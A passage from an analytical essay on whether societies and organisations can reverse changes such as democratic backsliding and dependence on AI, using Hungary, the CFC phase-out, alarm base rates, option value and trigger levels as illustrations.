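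Other countries' experience is mixed. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, cites a study of 102 attempts to reverse a slide towards autocracy between 1900 and 2023, of which nearly 70 percent ended in democracy. But a follow-up study found that, over the last thirty years, nine in ten of the democracies that recovered began to slide again within five years. Hungary could therefore count as a successful reversal in 2026 but not in 2031.

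### Hard counts and expert judgement

Judging one country is difficult, and scholars also disagree about whether democracy has declined worldwide. Freedom House's 2026 report found a twentieth consecutive year of decline (Tudor, 2026, *Four lessons democrats can learn from Hungary’s election*). Ratings like these rely heavily on experts' answers to questions such as whether an election was free and fair.

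Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at countable outcomes. Ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen, and leaders were evading term limits no more often than before. More journalists were in jail, but fewer had died for doing their job. Little and Meng accept that democracy declined in Hungary, but they found little sign of a global decline over the past decade. They suggest that constant news about threats to democracy may have made the experts stricter. Alternatively, leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the counts miss.

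Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. V-Dem's experts rate narrow matters, such as violence at a particular election, against written definitions, which leaves less room for a general mood to affect the score. If one of five experts becomes more pessimistic than the rest, V-Dem's statistical model gives that expert less weight. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model could not correct for all five becoming more pessimistic together, but they tested for such a shift and found no evidence of it.

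Little and Meng also argue that hard counts contain hidden judgements, as in the case of Hungary. They cite an estimate that ruling parties lost about a third of elections in the 2000s. At that rate, the chance of winning three in a row, as Orbán did after 2010, is (2/3)³, or 30 percent. The chance would fall below 5 percent only after eight wins in a row, or 32 years. But Hungarians had voted out their government at four of the previous five elections. At that rate, the chance of three wins in a row is (1/5)³, or less than 1 percent. Both calculations use the same count, so someone has to judge which comparison is fair.

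The length of the period compared also matters. Knutsen and colleagues could hardly see a global trend in one-year changes, but over the ten years to 2022, 32 countries had clearly declined and only 11 had clearly improved. A gradual loss is therefore easier to detect by comparing distant years as well as neighbouring ones.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) tried to combine the two approaches by using countable facts to predict the experts' scores. It found that democracy had declined, but later and less than some of the original ratings suggested. Replacing the experts with AI would not settle the dispute, because *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) found that some language models consistently rated countries too harshly and others too generously.

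In Hungary, the experts saw the change in the rules years before the election results could have revealed it. Expert judgement is therefore the better early signal, provided someone checks whether the experts' standards have shifted. Inspectors of AI use could give ratings on a narrow question, such as whether an office could settle 100 claims tomorrow without its AI system. Each year they could re-rate twenty old files with the dates removed. If they scored these files lower than before, their standards would have become stricter, and a fall in the new ratings would be weaker evidence of a real decline.

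### A technology that the world gave up

The withdrawal of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is one of the best examples of people reversing their dependence on a technology. In the 1980s factories made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year for refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica.

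Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by the end of the century. They then tightened the schedule, and rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join was expensive. The small number of producers also helped. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, and it expected to sell the replacements.

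In 1987, many uses of CFCs had no commercial substitute ready, and the Montreal Protocol's deadlines gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. A survey of what was available that year would have made CFCs look harder to give up than they were. A survey of AI users today could mislead in the same way.

But people gave up a chemical and kept their refrigerators, so in that respect the case resembles the Pentagon's replacement of Claude more than a return to working without AI. It would be a closer precedent if the goal were to replace a dangerous kind of AI system with a safer one. The ozone layer is also recovering much more slowly than industry changed. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected the layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition around 2066.

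### Why the record looks worse than it is

A reversal can refute the claim that a change is irreversible, but no event can confirm it, so Hungary and CFCs are weak evidence that such claims are usually wrong. Suppose analysts call 100 changes irreversible and are right about 70. If half of the other 30 are reversed within twenty years, the record will then contain 15 mistakes and no confirmed successes.

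Corrales and Stokes (2026), in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, studied 27 cases since 1999 in which elected leaders weakened democracy. In 20 of them, the leader left office without establishing a full autocracy. Only Nicaragua and Venezuela became consolidated autocracies, and the other five cases fit neither group. The United States has since removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Corrales and Stokes consider a return to democracy there an open question.

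Forecasts with dates are easier to score. "Orbán can stay indefinitely" could be proved wrong but never confirmed, whereas "Fidesz will win the next two elections" would have been right or wrong by 2030 at the latest.

A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. On the podcast *Democracy in Question?*, the political scientist Zsolt Enyedi argued that Hungary's membership of the EU had limited Orbán's ability to create a full autocracy. If scholars' warnings helped persuade the EU to pressure Orbán, they also helped make the gloomiest forecasts wrong, though the size of this effect is unknown.

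*On Autocracy, Hungary, and the Cost of Crying Wolf* (Kedhi, 2026) used Orbán's concession to attack the analysts who had called his government an autocracy. Such criticism is part of the harm a false alarm does, because it makes the next warning easier to ignore.

### How often an alarm would be right

If points of no return are rare, even a good indicator will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 organisations in 1,000 are close to a point of no return. An indicator correctly flags 80 percent of them (16) and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 980 (98). Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 percent, are correct.

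Acting on such an alarm can still be sensible. If it costs c and prevents a loss of L whenever the alarm is right, it pays on average when

0.14 × L > c,

so when the loss is more than about seven times the cost. If the action works only half the time, the loss has to be more than fourteen times the cost.

The result depends heavily on how common the danger is.

| Share of organisations near a point of no return | Share of alarms that are right | How many times the cost the loss must be |
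|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 4 percent | 26 |
| 2 percent | 14 percent | 7 |
| 10 percent | 47 percent | 2 |

Nobody knows which row applies to dependence on AI, because no one has a list of past cases to count. The rates of 80 and 10 percent are also optimistic, since rising variance in the beehives did no better than chance.

An organisation that this indicator does not flag is fairly likely to be safe. The indicator misses four of the 20 endangered organisations, so about 0.5 percent of the 886 it does not flag are endangered, compared with 2 percent of all organisations. But repeated testing adds false alarms. If a safe organisation has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each year, independently of other years, it has a 65 percent chance of at least one over ten years.

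A second indicator helps if its errors differ from those of the first. With two equally good indicators whose errors are unrelated, about 13 endangered organisations and 10 safe ones would set off both, so 57 percent of double alarms would be correct. If both rely on the same usage records, they may share the same errors, in which case the second adds little. A short reversal test would be a better second check than another statistic from those records.

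Officials should publish the expected error rate before the first alarm. If people know that six alarms in seven will be false, five false ones in a row should not cause a scandal. People should also know that a true alarm looks false when officials act on it and prevent the loss. If officials acted on all 114 alarms and prevented every loss, the public would see no disaster after any of them.

### The value of keeping an option open

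An uncertain alarm can also justify waiting before an irreversible step. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own when people will know more later, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Suppose the insurance office already uses an AI system and is deciding whether to close its last team of human clerks, which it could never rebuild. Closing the team now would save £30,000 this year. The system has a 70 percent chance of being reliable, and the office will know by next year whether it is. From then on, having no team is worth £100,000 if the system is reliable and costs £150,000 if it is not.

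| Plan | Average result |
|---|---|
| Close the team now | 30,000 + 0.7 × 100,000 − 0.3 × 150,000 = £55,000 |
| Wait, then close it only if the system proves reliable | 0.7 × 100,000 = £70,000 |
| Wait, then close it whatever happens | 0.7 × 100,000 − 0.3 × 150,000 = £25,000 |

A manager who compares only closing the team now with closing it next year will close it now, because £55,000 is more than £25,000. This comparison leaves out the chance to change the plan after learning about the system, which is worth £45,000 (£70,000 minus £25,000). Henry showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages in this way will take irreversible steps too often.

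Closing the team now would still be better if it saved more than the £45,000, say £50,000 this year. The argument for waiting also fails if the office would learn nothing in the meantime. People often find out how reliable a system is only by using it, so the office should keep both the system and the clerks for the year. Collingridge prefers decisions with a low control cost for much the same reason.

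The main objection is that waiting can also cause permanent harm. If a hospital delays an AI system that finds tumours, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. The economist Charles Kolstad made a related point about climate policy in 1996. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, but money spent on equipment to reduce emissions cannot be recovered either, so uncertainty can favour acting later as well as sooner.

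The objection is much stronger against delaying the use of AI than against keeping people who could manage without it. The hospital could introduce the tumour system at once and still pay for its doctors to practise without it.

### Setting trigger levels in advance

The same arithmetic helps to decide when to act. A response that costs c and would prevent a loss of L is worthwhile once the chance of that loss is above c/L. If losing its ability to settle claims by hand would cost an office £1 million, hiring two trainees for £60,000 is worthwhile when the risk is above 6 percent, provided that two are enough to prevent the loss. Rebuilding the whole team for £400,000 is worthwhile only above 40 percent. An alarm that is right 14 percent of the time would therefore justify hiring the trainees but not rebuilding the team. Several triggers, each with a more expensive response than the last,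 are better than one trigger for a drastic response that people will be reluctant to order.

A trigger also has to allow for delay. If the office needs at least six trained clerks, loses one a year and takes two years to train a replacement, it has to start hiring when it still has eight.

Agreeing on the level early helps only if people can't easily change it later. In the 1990s a Hungarian government with more than two thirds of the seats added a rule that only four fifths of parliament could replace the constitution. But a two-thirds majority could still repeal that rule, and Orbán's party did so soon after 2010. Similarly, an insurer's manager should need the agreement of someone outside the firm, such as a regulator, to lower the minimum number of clerks.

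Once a trigger is public, people have a reason to manipulate the number it depends on. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them for control. An office that must employ six clerks might give the title to six people who have never settled a claim. Volkswagen similarly installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

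Regulators can look for signs of such behaviour in the figures. If 40 of 200 insurers report exactly six clerks, but only two report five and about 15 each report seven and eight, some of those sixes are probably not genuine. But firms may also honestly hire only the six they need to comply, so an inspector would have to test the clerks to find out.

Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to manipulate, but the public could not tell whether officials had ignored it. It would be better to publish the trigger and the required response while keeping the details of the test secret. For example, a regulator could announce that every insurer must be able to settle 60 claims a day without AI, then choose the day and the claims at random.
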